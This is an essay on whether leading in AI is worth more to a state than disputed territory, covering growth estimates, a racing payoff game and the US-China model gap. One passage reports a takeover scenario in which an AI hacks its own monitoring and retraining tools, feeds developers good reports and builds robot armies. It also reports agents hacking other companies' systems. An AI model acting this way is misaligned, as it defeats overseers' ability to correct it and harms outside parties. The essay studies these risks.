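# Is leading in AI worth more to a state than disputed territory, and does the prize drive a race?

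## The argument, and what has to be true for it to hold

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump said at the White House that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". He said the contest, above all with China, would have a winner and a loser, and probably no second place. The news agency IANS reported the remark together with two documents he signed that day: a voluntary safety accord with the leaders of six technology companies and an executive order on vocabulary. Federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" under the order, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as "ushering in super intelligence". So Trump was talking about AI in general, not only about the machines far beyond human ability that researchers usually mean by the term.

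His remark is a short form of an argument that many officials and analysts hold in one version or another. States still quarrel over land and sea. Taiwan, Kashmir and much of the South China Sea are all contested territory, meaning that more than one state claims the place, or that one state wants it and another holds it. According to the argument, the country that leads in AI will gain more than it could from any such territory, and states will therefore keep developing AI even when they fear it. The argument has four premises:

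1. AI will add very large amounts to economic output.
2. The leading country will keep much of that gain.
3. What it keeps is worth more than anything states can win by taking or holding territory.
4. States will therefore pursue the lead even at the risk of catastrophe.

If AI adds little to output, leading in it is useful, as leading in shipbuilding is, but not worth risking a catastrophe for. If AI adds a great deal but the gain spreads everywhere within a year or two, the leader gets almost nothing extra, and a cautious state could let its rival go first and then copy. If the lead is worth having but worth less than a disputed province, states have no reason to put it above their land disputes. And if the premise about catastrophe is false, even an enormous gain would not cause a race, because governments would find a way to hold back together or to share.

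The step from territory to catastrophe is the least explained part of the argument. States have accepted the risks of war over land, and the thought seems to be that they will accept at least the same risks for something worth more. That follows only if they wanted the land for its economic value. If they fought for national identity or a defensible border, the land's economic value is a poor guide to the risks they would accept for money. A race also doesn't strictly depend on the comparison with territory. A state will race if the gain outweighs the danger and exceeds what it could get by restraint, whether or not the gain is also worth more than a disputed territory such as Kashmir.

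### Putting the gain into numbers

The prize for leading in AI is the difference between what a country gains by coming first and what it would gain by coming second, and it can be a small part of the total gain. Suppose a country has a gross domestic product (GDP, the value of all the finished goods and services it produces in a year) of $30 trillion, roughly that of the United States. Suppose also that AI raises its GDP by 10 percent, or $3 trillion a year, but that it would have got $2.7 trillion of this as runner-up, by buying or copying the leader's systems. Coming first is then worth only $300 billion a year. These numbers are only for illustration. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), from the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, lists estimates of AI's effect on GDP from 1 percent to more than 45 percent.

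The $300 billion is a flow, an amount per year. A territory is a stock, something a state owns all at once, and the two stand to each other as rent does to the price of a house. To compare them, economists turn the flow into a present value: the single sum today that is worth as much as the whole stream of future gains. Later gains count for less. At a discount rate of 5 percent, $100 due next year is worth about $95 now. If the gain goes on for ever at the same level, the calculation takes one line:

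present value = yearly gain ÷ discount rate = $300 billion ÷ 0.05 = $6 trillion

If the advantage lasts only ten years, the same $300 billion a year is worth about $2.3 trillion. The duration of a lead therefore matters about as much as its size.

The sums also depend on which AI one has in mind, so two people who disagree about the prize may be picturing different machines. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all of it. The boundary is blurred, because a machine able to do every human task at computer speed would already be superintelligent, as the Council of Economic Advisers remarks. The Council mostly leaves AGI out of its analysis because it thinks AGI would bring explosive growth and a very different world. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes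 instead of "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and have every tool available to a person working at a computer. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build it.

### Who holds which premise

The claim about output has the most supporters. Trump has called AI "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (October 2026). Fifteen months earlier, his administration promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once in its main statement of AI policy, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

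The same plan contains the clearest official statement of the claim that the leader keeps the gain. The White House wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". The trade publication Breaking Defense read this as describing a winner-take-all contest between great powers. The belief crosses party lines. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country behind on AI will be behind everywhere.

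The support for this premise is weaker than it first appears, because much of it concerns countries that use AI rather than the country that leads. The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will bring a second Great Divergence, the historians' name for the period when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest. But the gain it foresees goes to "countries that embrace it", as quoted in Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026), and a country can embrace a technology that it did not invent. The summary of a 2024 interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, makes a much more dramatic forecast, in which countries that delay fall behind rivals with economies ten, then a hundred, then a thousand times as large as their own. That danger also comes from staying out of AI, which a country in close second place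 has not done.

Some people do think the gain depends on building the best models oneself. The policy researcher Anton Leicht told 80000_Hours (2026), in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, that most countries without frontier AI (the most capable models in existence at a given time) will by default get the risks and few of the benefits. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He thought growth of tens of percent a year was plausible once robots do physical work, and expected the GDP of the leaders to "trounce those behind" within a decade at most. That would follow if the growth rates are right, since an economy growing at 30 percent a year becomes almost 14 times as large in ten years, while one growing at 2 percent grows by about a fifth. The gap opens only if the country behind cannot soon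 start growing as fast. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* adds the condition that a country or trading bloc would need to start with more than half of world GDP, which the United States and its allies together already have.

The main critics dispute this point. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks so fast that a leader often speeds up its rivals. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the approach within four months. Arbel and Tokson also see few of the network effects that let a first mover keep a market. They think an American lead is worth having in much the same way as a lead in any other global industry.

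The comparison with territory is mostly implicit. Aschenbrenner comes near it when he writes that more is at stake than the advantage in "some far-flung proxy war", but he is comparing the survival of democracy with a minor conflict, and he puts no value on any piece of land. His other reference to territory is to Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. He asks readers to imagine that most of the world's uranium had been in Berlin in 1960. In that example the land matters because of the technology, so it is hard to treat the two as rival prizes.

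Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that advanced AI embodies intellectual property "maybe worth as much as the planet" (*Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*). If so, it is worth more than any province, and the premise about territory follows. The context weakens this evidence, because Shulman was explaining why a country that has fallen behind might be tempted by an offer of services from an AI that has escaped its developers. His figure is a loose estimate of what the technology is worth to a state that has none of it. The gain from coming first instead of second could be far smaller.

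### Two prizes

A country that grows richer through AI need not make its rival poorer, and may well make it richer through trade. Military advantage is relative, so the other side loses whatever security one side gains from it. Officials tend to group these economic and military gains together. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States must win the race to remain "the leading economic and military power", according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

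Aschenbrenner's case is mainly military. He compares a lead in AI to the coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when its weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that superintelligent AI researchers could make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's was. He thinks it might even let the leading state destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would, since many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack. They add that a military lead lasts only if the leading state uses it to conquer or permanently disable the other side, and that few politicians who talk of winning have said they intend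 to do so.

If a lead in AI would allow one state to disarm another, there is no need to estimate what a disputed territory is worth, because the leading state could take whatever land it wanted. If the military advantage is modest or brief, the argument has to rest on the economic gains from leading in AI, and those have to be compared with the value of the territory.

### Why states might race in spite of the danger

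These writers worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop or correct them. Shulman described one way this could happen. The tools for monitoring and retraining an AI are software, and a capable enough system could break into the computers that run them. Its developers would keep receiving good reports while it helped build the factories and robot armies it would later command. In 2023 he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. Governments have had smaller warnings since. Hindustan Times reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of their AI agents going rogue and hacking into other companies' systems, and that Amodei had called for slower development of new models.

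A state that believed this might still race because it faced what Shulman called a "foolish prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Each cell in the table below gives country A's payoff first and country B's second. Higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
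| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

People who expect this outcome view it very differently. Amodei finds it tragic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilization will struggle to restrain it at all. Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty fanciful because a few months' lead might be decisive and the temptation to cheat would be too great, so he concludes that the United States must win. But his forecast for China was still conditional in 2024, when he wrote about what Beijing would do once it recognized the importance of AGI.

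The US military has turned a version of the premise into policy. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War issued three memoranda, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) sums up as an agenda for "wartime speed". In a memo quoted by Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Hegseth was writing about military AI, and imperfect alignment includes failures much milder than the loss of control, so he did not go as far as accepting a catastrophe.

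The table leaves out the fact that loss of control would hurt both countries, whoever caused it. Suppose that racing by either side brings a one-in-three chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Racing alone now gives A an average of 4 × ⅔, or about 2.7, which is less than the 3 it gets if both hold back. If B races, A faces the danger either way and still does better by racing, with an average of about 1.3 rather than 0.7. This is a trust game, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only for fear that the other will. With these payoffs, the game becomes a trust game once the chance of disaster passes one in four. Formal models of the race use more careful numbers, but which of the two games results still depends on the size of the prize and the size of the shared danger.

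The argument also depends on what governments believe about the danger. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and a leader who puts the danger near zero is playing the game in the table, whatever the true odds. If Trump is such a leader, he is a poor example of a state pursuing AI despite its fears. Shulman thought better evidence could change the game. He told Patel that if experiments clearly showed AI systems were planning a takeover, each government would have more reason to hold back and to expect the other to do the same.

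## Estimating how much AI will add to output

The prize for leading in AI is a share of what AI adds to output, so its value depends on the total. Estimates of that total differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Economists produce them by adding up savings task by task, extrapolating from what businesses already do, or building growth models in which machines replace the workforce.

### Adding up the savings on each task

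The economist Daron Acemoglu published the estimate that most later ones revise. He reasoned in 2024 that the gain to a whole economy is roughly the sum of the gains on single tasks, each weighted by what the economy spends on it. Economists know this as Hulten's theorem. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the four numbers he used:

gain = exposed tasks as a share of GDP × share of those worth automating × cost saved on each × labour's share of the cost

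gain = 20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% ≈ 0.66%

AI can help with a fifth of the economy's work, firms find it profitable to use on about a quarter of that work within ten years, and it then saves about a quarter of the labour cost. The calculation includes only labour costs because AI saves wages but not the cost of buildings and machines. The result is a 0.66 percent gain in total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In a $30 trillion economy, that is about $200 billion a year by the end of the ten years, much less than one year of normal growth.

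In the same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got an estimate ten times as large as Acemoglu's. None of their inputs differs from his by more than a factor of three, but every difference raises the estimate, and the formula multiplies the inputs together.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues provided a new set of inputs in September 2026 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. The paper presents three scenarios for the United States in 2030 and attaches no probabilities to them. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it, and some of the inputs come from records of how people use the company's model Claude.

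| | Tasks AI can affect | Share of these done with AI | Saving on each | Labour's share | Gain in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.7% by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 3.1% by 2030 |
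| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 13.4% by 2030 |

Korinek and colleagues measure the saving in logarithms, so a saving of 0.45 means a task costs 36 percent less, and 0.80 means it costs 55 percent less.

GDP rises by more than TFP because a more productive economy also attracts investment, so the two figures should not be compared directly. In the substantial scenario, TFP rises by 3.1 percent, the capital stock by 13.8 percent and GDP by 8.3 percent, relative to an economy without AI. The GDP gain is 1.6 percent in the modest scenario and 32.4 percent in the extreme one. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts US GDP in the modest scenario at $34.1 trillion. Together with the percentage gains, this implies that by 2030 AI adds about $0.5 trillion a year in the modest scenario, $2.8 trillion in the substantial one and $10.9 trillion in the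 extreme one.

The formula lets people argue about each input separately and look for evidence on it, but it's easy to misuse. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, a 2025 paper based on experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, extrapolates the improvement in AI models and multiplies 19.9% × 175.1% × 57% to get a gain of 20 percent in ten years. It takes the first number as the share of tasks AI can automate. The second is the increase in a worker's productivity, but the formula needs the cost saving. When a worker becomes 175 percent more productive, the task costs 64 percent less, and using that number gives a gain of about 7 percent. The calculation also leaves out the share of exposed tasks that are worth automating, which Acemoglu puts at 23 percent. Including it reduces the gain to less than 2 percent.

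*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes a more basic objection, that the method counts savings on work people already do but leaves out discoveries. It argues that even a modest shift towards research that runs on computing power could double productivity growth. Korinek and colleagues included research in their model and found that it adds little by 2030. They assume that AI doesn't change the share of GDP spent on research, so if AI makes GDP 5 percent larger, the research budget is 5 percent larger too. This raises TFP growth from 1.00 to at most 1.05 percent a year. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030. They call this a lower bound because their model omits some of the ways automation and research speed each other up. Their estimate is probably a fair approximation over four years, but may not be over twenty.

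### Extrapolating from what businesses do now

Another approach measures how many firms use AI and how much more they produce with it, then projects the gain forward along an assumed path of adoption. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has published estimates of this kind that also account for how exposed each sector is to AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that OECD economists expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in highly exposed countries, which compounds to between 4 and 14 percent. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects only 1.5 percent by 2035.

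Estimates of how much AI will add to output are weakest in their starting data, because AI has so far had little visible effect on national productivity. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen 2026) uses Census Bureau surveys to report that about 18 percent of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. The share has kept rising, but *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues 2026), which draws on a survey of executives at typical US firms, describes adoption as widespread but shallow. The executives saw productivity gains, mostly from new products and higher demand and less from cutting costs. Measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived.

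US labour productivity has risen well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City study, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) find that industries that use more AI grew faster, but that a few industries account for most of the pickup and AI adoption explains little of it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, add that the causes probably predate generative AI.

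Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, suggest why experiments keep finding large gains that don't show up in economy-wide figures. An experiment usually measures one task, such as how fast a programmer writes code. If the firm still has to wait for testing or for a customer's approval, faster code adds little to what it sells. They also point out that measured gains from earlier general-purpose technologies came years after the investment.

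A rough calculation shows that AI would have had little visible effect by mid-2026 even if it worked as well as its makers hope. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could then affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that people used it for 10 percent of the work on those tasks. With their range of savings, 0.30 to 0.45, the formula gives a total gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent over more than two years, which is smaller than normal swings in productivity. Their three scenarios also diverge almost entirely after 2027. The lack of a visible effect in the 2026 data is therefore weak evidence against a large effect later, though it does rule out that a large effect has already arrived.

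Investment is much easier to see. Soto and colleagues find that AI-related spending has added noticeably to US growth since the start of 2025, although imports of computer equipment cancel much of the gain in some quarters. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips and other inputs enough to raise overall inflation. An estimate of what AI adds to output in the long run should leave these effects out, because building and equipping a data centre raises GDP whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive, and the effect on growth fades when construction slows. Wall Street forecasters expect this to happen and predict US growth of 1.9 to 2.5 percent in 2027, down from 2.6 percent in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026).

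Nonetheless, 69 percent of chief economists in a September 2026 World Economic Forum survey expected AI to produce meaningful productivity gains within a year, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate, but data centres may not deliver comparable* (2026).

### When machines replace the workforce

Both methods so far assume an economy that still runs on human work. The highest estimates come from asking what happens when it doesn't. In a standard growth model, output depends on labour and capital, and investment can increase only the capital. Ever more machines per worker help less and less, so growth settles at a pace set by population and new ideas. If AI and robots can do every job, investment can increase the workforce too, and nothing slows the process down until natural resources run short. Growth then follows from a short equation:

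growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out each year

Researchers usually use "explosive growth" to mean growth in world output of 30 percent a year or more, about ten times its recent pace. At 30 percent, output doubles every 2.6 years. Korinek and colleagues assume that US capital is worth 3.5 years of output, which is about 29 cents of annual output per dollar of capital. If people reinvest a quarter of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, the equation gives growth of 0.25 × 0.29 − 0.05, or about 2 percent, which is no faster than today. For 30 percent growth, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.40 of output a year. Replacing workers is therefore not enough for explosive growth. Capital must also produce output equal to its own value in about nine months, or in about 17 months if people reinvest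 half of output.

Carl Shulman thinks they could do so easily. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* he works through the parts of a machine economy one at a time:

- **Chips.** An H100, a leading AI chip at the time of the 2024 interview, cost about $30,000 and did roughly as many calculations per second as he thinks a human brain does. A skilled worker on $100 an hour earns that much in 300 hours.
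- **Robots.** An industrial robot costs $50,000 to $100,000. With good enough software it could replace several factory workers, so it too would pay for itself in well under a year.
- **Energy.** The best solar cells return the energy that went into making them in less than a year, and in about two-thirds of a year in a sunny desert. Solar panels cost around $1,800 per watt in the 1950s and about $1 now. Shulman expects AI research to bring further progress of the same kind, and a doubling time for energy of about one month.

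He adds that some organisms already double faster. Cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days, using only sunlight and materials from their surroundings. These organisms are living machines that copy all of their own parts, so physics allows self-replication at this speed.

The chip argument is weaker than it looks because it values the chip's work at today's wages. If companies made enough chips to do the work of billions of people, the price of that work would collapse. At $1 an hour, the same chip would need 30,000 hours, or about three and a half years, to earn back its cost. The energy argument doesn't have this problem, since it compares joules with joules, but it does leave out some of the energy needed to grow fast. As Shulman concedes, the usual studies spread the energy used to build a solar factory over many years of panel production, and an industry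 that doubles every year would have to recover that energy sooner. Even if energy took 30 times as long to double as he estimates, though, that would still be fast enough for growth of 30 percent a year.

Automated research would add to this. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which AI automates both production and research. In these models, better technology produces more machines, which do more research, so the growth rate keeps rising.

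Decades of cheaper computers haven't already had a similar effect, Shulman argues, because computers could do only a few of the economy's tasks. Once they had replaced the clerks who did arithmetic by hand, a billion times more arithmetic was of little use without more of everything else. He estimates that doubling the world's computing power has raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling, and expects this to rise to a full doubling or more as AI learns to do whole jobs.

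### The Baumol objection

The main objection to explosive growth starts from the economist William Baumol's observation that when some industries become more productive and others don't, the slow ones take up a growing share of spending. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, so its price has risen relative to the price of factory goods. If AI makes software and legal advice almost free, people will spend most of their money on whatever AI can't speed up, and the economy's growth rate will fall towards the growth rate of those sectors. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) traces the argument through a series of growth models. Aghion and two coauthors found in 2017 that the sectors hardest to improve hold growth down even when AI automates research, and Jones and Tonetti reached a similar result in 2026 for an economy in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

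How much this limits growth depends on how much work is left for people. Suppose that labour is the only input, AI does half of all work for free, and the economy needs both halves in fixed proportion. Everyone moves to the half that AI can't do, and output doubles but can rise no further. If people can substitute one kind of work for another to the extent that Korinek and colleagues assume, output can rise at most fourfold. If AI does 90 percent of work for free, output can rise at most tenfold with fixed proportions and at most a hundredfold with that degree of substitution.

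Baumol's argument limits how far output can rise much more than how fast it can rise. If output rose fourfold over ten years, it would still grow by about 15 percent a year. Korinek and colleagues include this kind of bottleneck in their model and leave out robots, yet growth in their extreme scenario reaches 15 percent in 2030. The argument is a strong objection to the idea that growth will keep accelerating forever, but it counts against a very large gain in the next few decades only if people keep doing a substantial share of the work.

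Shulman thinks few jobs would stay human just because customers prefer people. His example is nannying, which many would call a safe job. The robot he imagines would be available day and night, with complete medical knowledge and experience from caring for millions of children. He thinks most parents would not work all day to pay for a human who did the job worse. His argument is convincing about what such a robot could do, but it has little bearing on jobs that the law reserves for people, such as judging.

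In the model Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) present in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the value of AI's output can grow only as fast as people's capacity to check it. AI can produce far more work than people have time to check, and using one AI to check another gives false confidence when both have the same blind spots. This limit would matter most on long projects with high stakes, where mistakes show up late. Companies in a hurry can get around it by using work that nobody has checked.

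Physical bottlenecks would mostly delay growth, because power plants, data centres and chip factories take years to build. Shulman notes that in 2022 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had about $100 billion of plant and equipment and yearly revenue of about $70 billion. A company that had to earn back its factories in one year would have to charge much more for its chips. He argues that buyers would pay, because the chips would still be cheap compared with the workers they replace. He also expects governments to allow faster building when the payoff is large enough, and points to how quickly China and Dubai have built cities. Natural resources are a far more distant limit, since the sunlight reaching Earth carries thousands of times as much energy as people use.

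Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have reviewed the whole debate, including regulation, physical limits and alignment. Karger and colleagues summarize their conclusion as roughly even odds of explosive growth, meaning growth ten times faster than normal, by 2100 if someone develops AI that can substitute broadly for human labour. Those are strikingly high odds for economists to give, but the forecast covers most of a century, and a state deciding whether to race cares more about the next ten or twenty years.

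### What economists and AI researchers expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues ran the most detailed survey of growth forecasts. They invited 4,866 experts, of whom 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers took part. They also surveyed 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the questions. They forecast US growth according to their own expectations, and then again assuming slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table shows the median forecasts of yearly GDP growth over the five years leading up to each date, for respondents' own expectations and for the rapid scenario.

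| | Own expectation, 2030 | Own expectation, 2050 | With rapid progress, 2030 | With rapid progress, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Economists surveyed about AI gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance. If it happens, their median forecast is 3.5 percent annual growth, which is far from explosive. Growth of 3.5 percent instead of 2.5 percent would still make the US economy $54.7 trillion in 2050 instead of $43.7 trillion, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The economists attributed their caution to slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, and the lack of precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country.

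Karger and colleagues found in their survey that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about whether it will arrive. Even when asked to imagine machines not far short of AGI, most respondents forecast growth rates that the United States has had before. These findings count against the explanation in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which is that high and low estimates differ because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't.

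The survey's forecasts differ from the 15 percent growth in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario largely because that scenario assumes AI actually does 30 percent of the economy's work by 2030. The survey described only what AI would be able to do, and reminded respondents that laws, habits and practical difficulties could delay its use. Some economists may also not have taken the rapid scenario at face value. Only a small fraction of those invited agreed to spend a day on the survey, so the exact medians deserve less weight than their distance from 30 percent.

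Ordinary Americans expect more from AI than these experts do. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, then ran the median answers through their model. The result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP about 8 percent higher by 2030. Opinions varied widely, with about 30 percent of respondents expecting AI to save no time on a task suited to it and 49 percent expecting it to at least halve the time.

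There is also a bet on whether US GDP per person will rise by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports odds of four to one against, which implies a chance of about 20 percent. This is only one wager, but it shows that some people will put money on growth far above the survey medians.

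### Why $15.7 trillion is not a national prize

The best-known estimate of AI's economic effect is older than all of these. *Sizing the Prize*, published by the consultancy PwC in 2017, forecast that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to world GDP in 2030. PwC's economists simulated the world economy with and without AI, found that AI could make it up to 14 percent larger, and converted the percentage into dollars. They attributed $6.6 trillion to higher productivity and $9.1 trillion to consumers buying more because products would get better and more personal. More than half of the total therefore depends on a guess about consumer demand made five years before ChatGPT was released.

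The number is a total for the whole world, though people who quote it in arguments about the AI race usually treat it as something one country could win. PwC assigned about $7 trillion of it to China and $3.7 trillion to North America. These shares come from comparing a world with AI to one without it, so they don't measure what a country would gain by leading. A country in second place would have AI too. The figure is also a yearly flow, not a present value.

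### Three scenarios for world output

The scenarios below start from a rounded figure of $120 trillion for annual world output and assume that, without AI, it would grow by 3 percent a year, to about $160 trillion after ten years. All amounts are in today's dollars.

The modest scenario applies the Penn Wharton estimate of 1.5 percent to the whole world. The large scenario uses 10 percent, a reasonable middle value because it lies inside the OECD's range and because Aghion and Bunel's TFP gain of 6.8 percent would become a GDP gain of about 11 percent once investment had caught up. In the explosive scenario, growth stays normal for five years and then jumps to 30 percent a year for the next five. Delaying the jump by two years would cut the extra output after ten years from $355 trillion to about $160 trillion.

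The evidence from 2026 fits both the modest and the large scenario. Explosive growth has no support in current data and little among economists, but it can't be left out, because even a 5 percent chance of it would add about $18 trillion to the probability-weighted average. That is more than the large scenario would add if it were certain. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore value AI very differently if one gives explosive growth a small chance and the other gives it none.

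| Scenario | What AI does | World output after ten years | Extra output per year, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Saves some cost on a small share of tasks | $162 trillion | $2.4 trillion (1.5%) |
| Large | Does much of today's mental work, with people still essential | $176 trillion | $16 trillion (10%) |
| Explosive | Replaces nearly all labour, with robots that pay for themselves within months | $515 trillion | $355 trillion (220%) |

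## Finding the part of the gain that depends on being first

Most of the extra output in these scenarios would arrive whoever built the best models. To find the part that a country gets only by leading, one makes two forecasts for the same country and subtracts:

prize = present value of its output if it leads − present value of its output if it comes second

Written out year by year, with F for the country's output if it leads, S for its output if it comes second and r for the discount rate, this is:

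prize = sum over all years t of (F in year t − S in year t) ÷ (1 + r)^t

People who estimate the value of winning often make the mistake of leaving out S, or of replacing it with what the country would produce with no AI at all. A country in second place keeps the rest of its economy, builds its own systems some months later and can buy or download many of the leader's. S falls far below F only if the leader can keep AI away from everyone else, or if a short delay grows into a long one.

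The simplest estimate assumes that a country in second place gets the same gain, but later. Suppose AI raises US output by 10 percent over ten years, as in the large scenario, and that the gain builds up evenly and then lasts. With the rest of GDP fixed at $30 trillion and a discount rate of 5 percent, the whole gain is worth about $49 trillion today. If the United States were seven months behind the leader, its output would be about 0.6 percent, or $175 billion a year, lower than if it led, until it caught up after ten years. That loss is worth $1.4 trillion today, so only about 3 percent of the gain depends on being first.

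This estimate leaves out what AI companies earn abroad. It also assumes that the lead never grows and that the runner-up has enough chips to use AI as widely as the leader does. Changing any of these assumptions could make the prize larger.

### How long the lead is

Epoch AI, a research group, combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data up to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

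The same lead can look trivial when measured by test scores. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap between US and Chinese models as "effectively closed", and the top US model led by 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at about 3 percent. But on Epoch's index, o3 and GPT-5.2, two OpenAI models released eight months apart, differ by only 3.5 percent. The scales differ, but a gap of 3 percent can amount to more than half a year of progress.

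In 2026, several groups measured the gap in months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, ran a set of benchmarks on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. It later found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also compared Chinese models with earlier US ones. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, measured the length of task that models can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes that work and notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity skills.

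| Measured by | What was behind what | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models behind US models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 behind the US frontier, June 2026 | about 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Leading Chinese open-weight models behind closed ones, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
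| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models behind closed ones, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models behind closed ones, to September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 behind closed models, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |

Anyone can download an open-weight model, while companies offer closed models only as a service. Because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, the gap between open-weight and closed models is a fair proxy for the gap between China and the United States. It doesn't account for stronger models that companies in either country haven't released.

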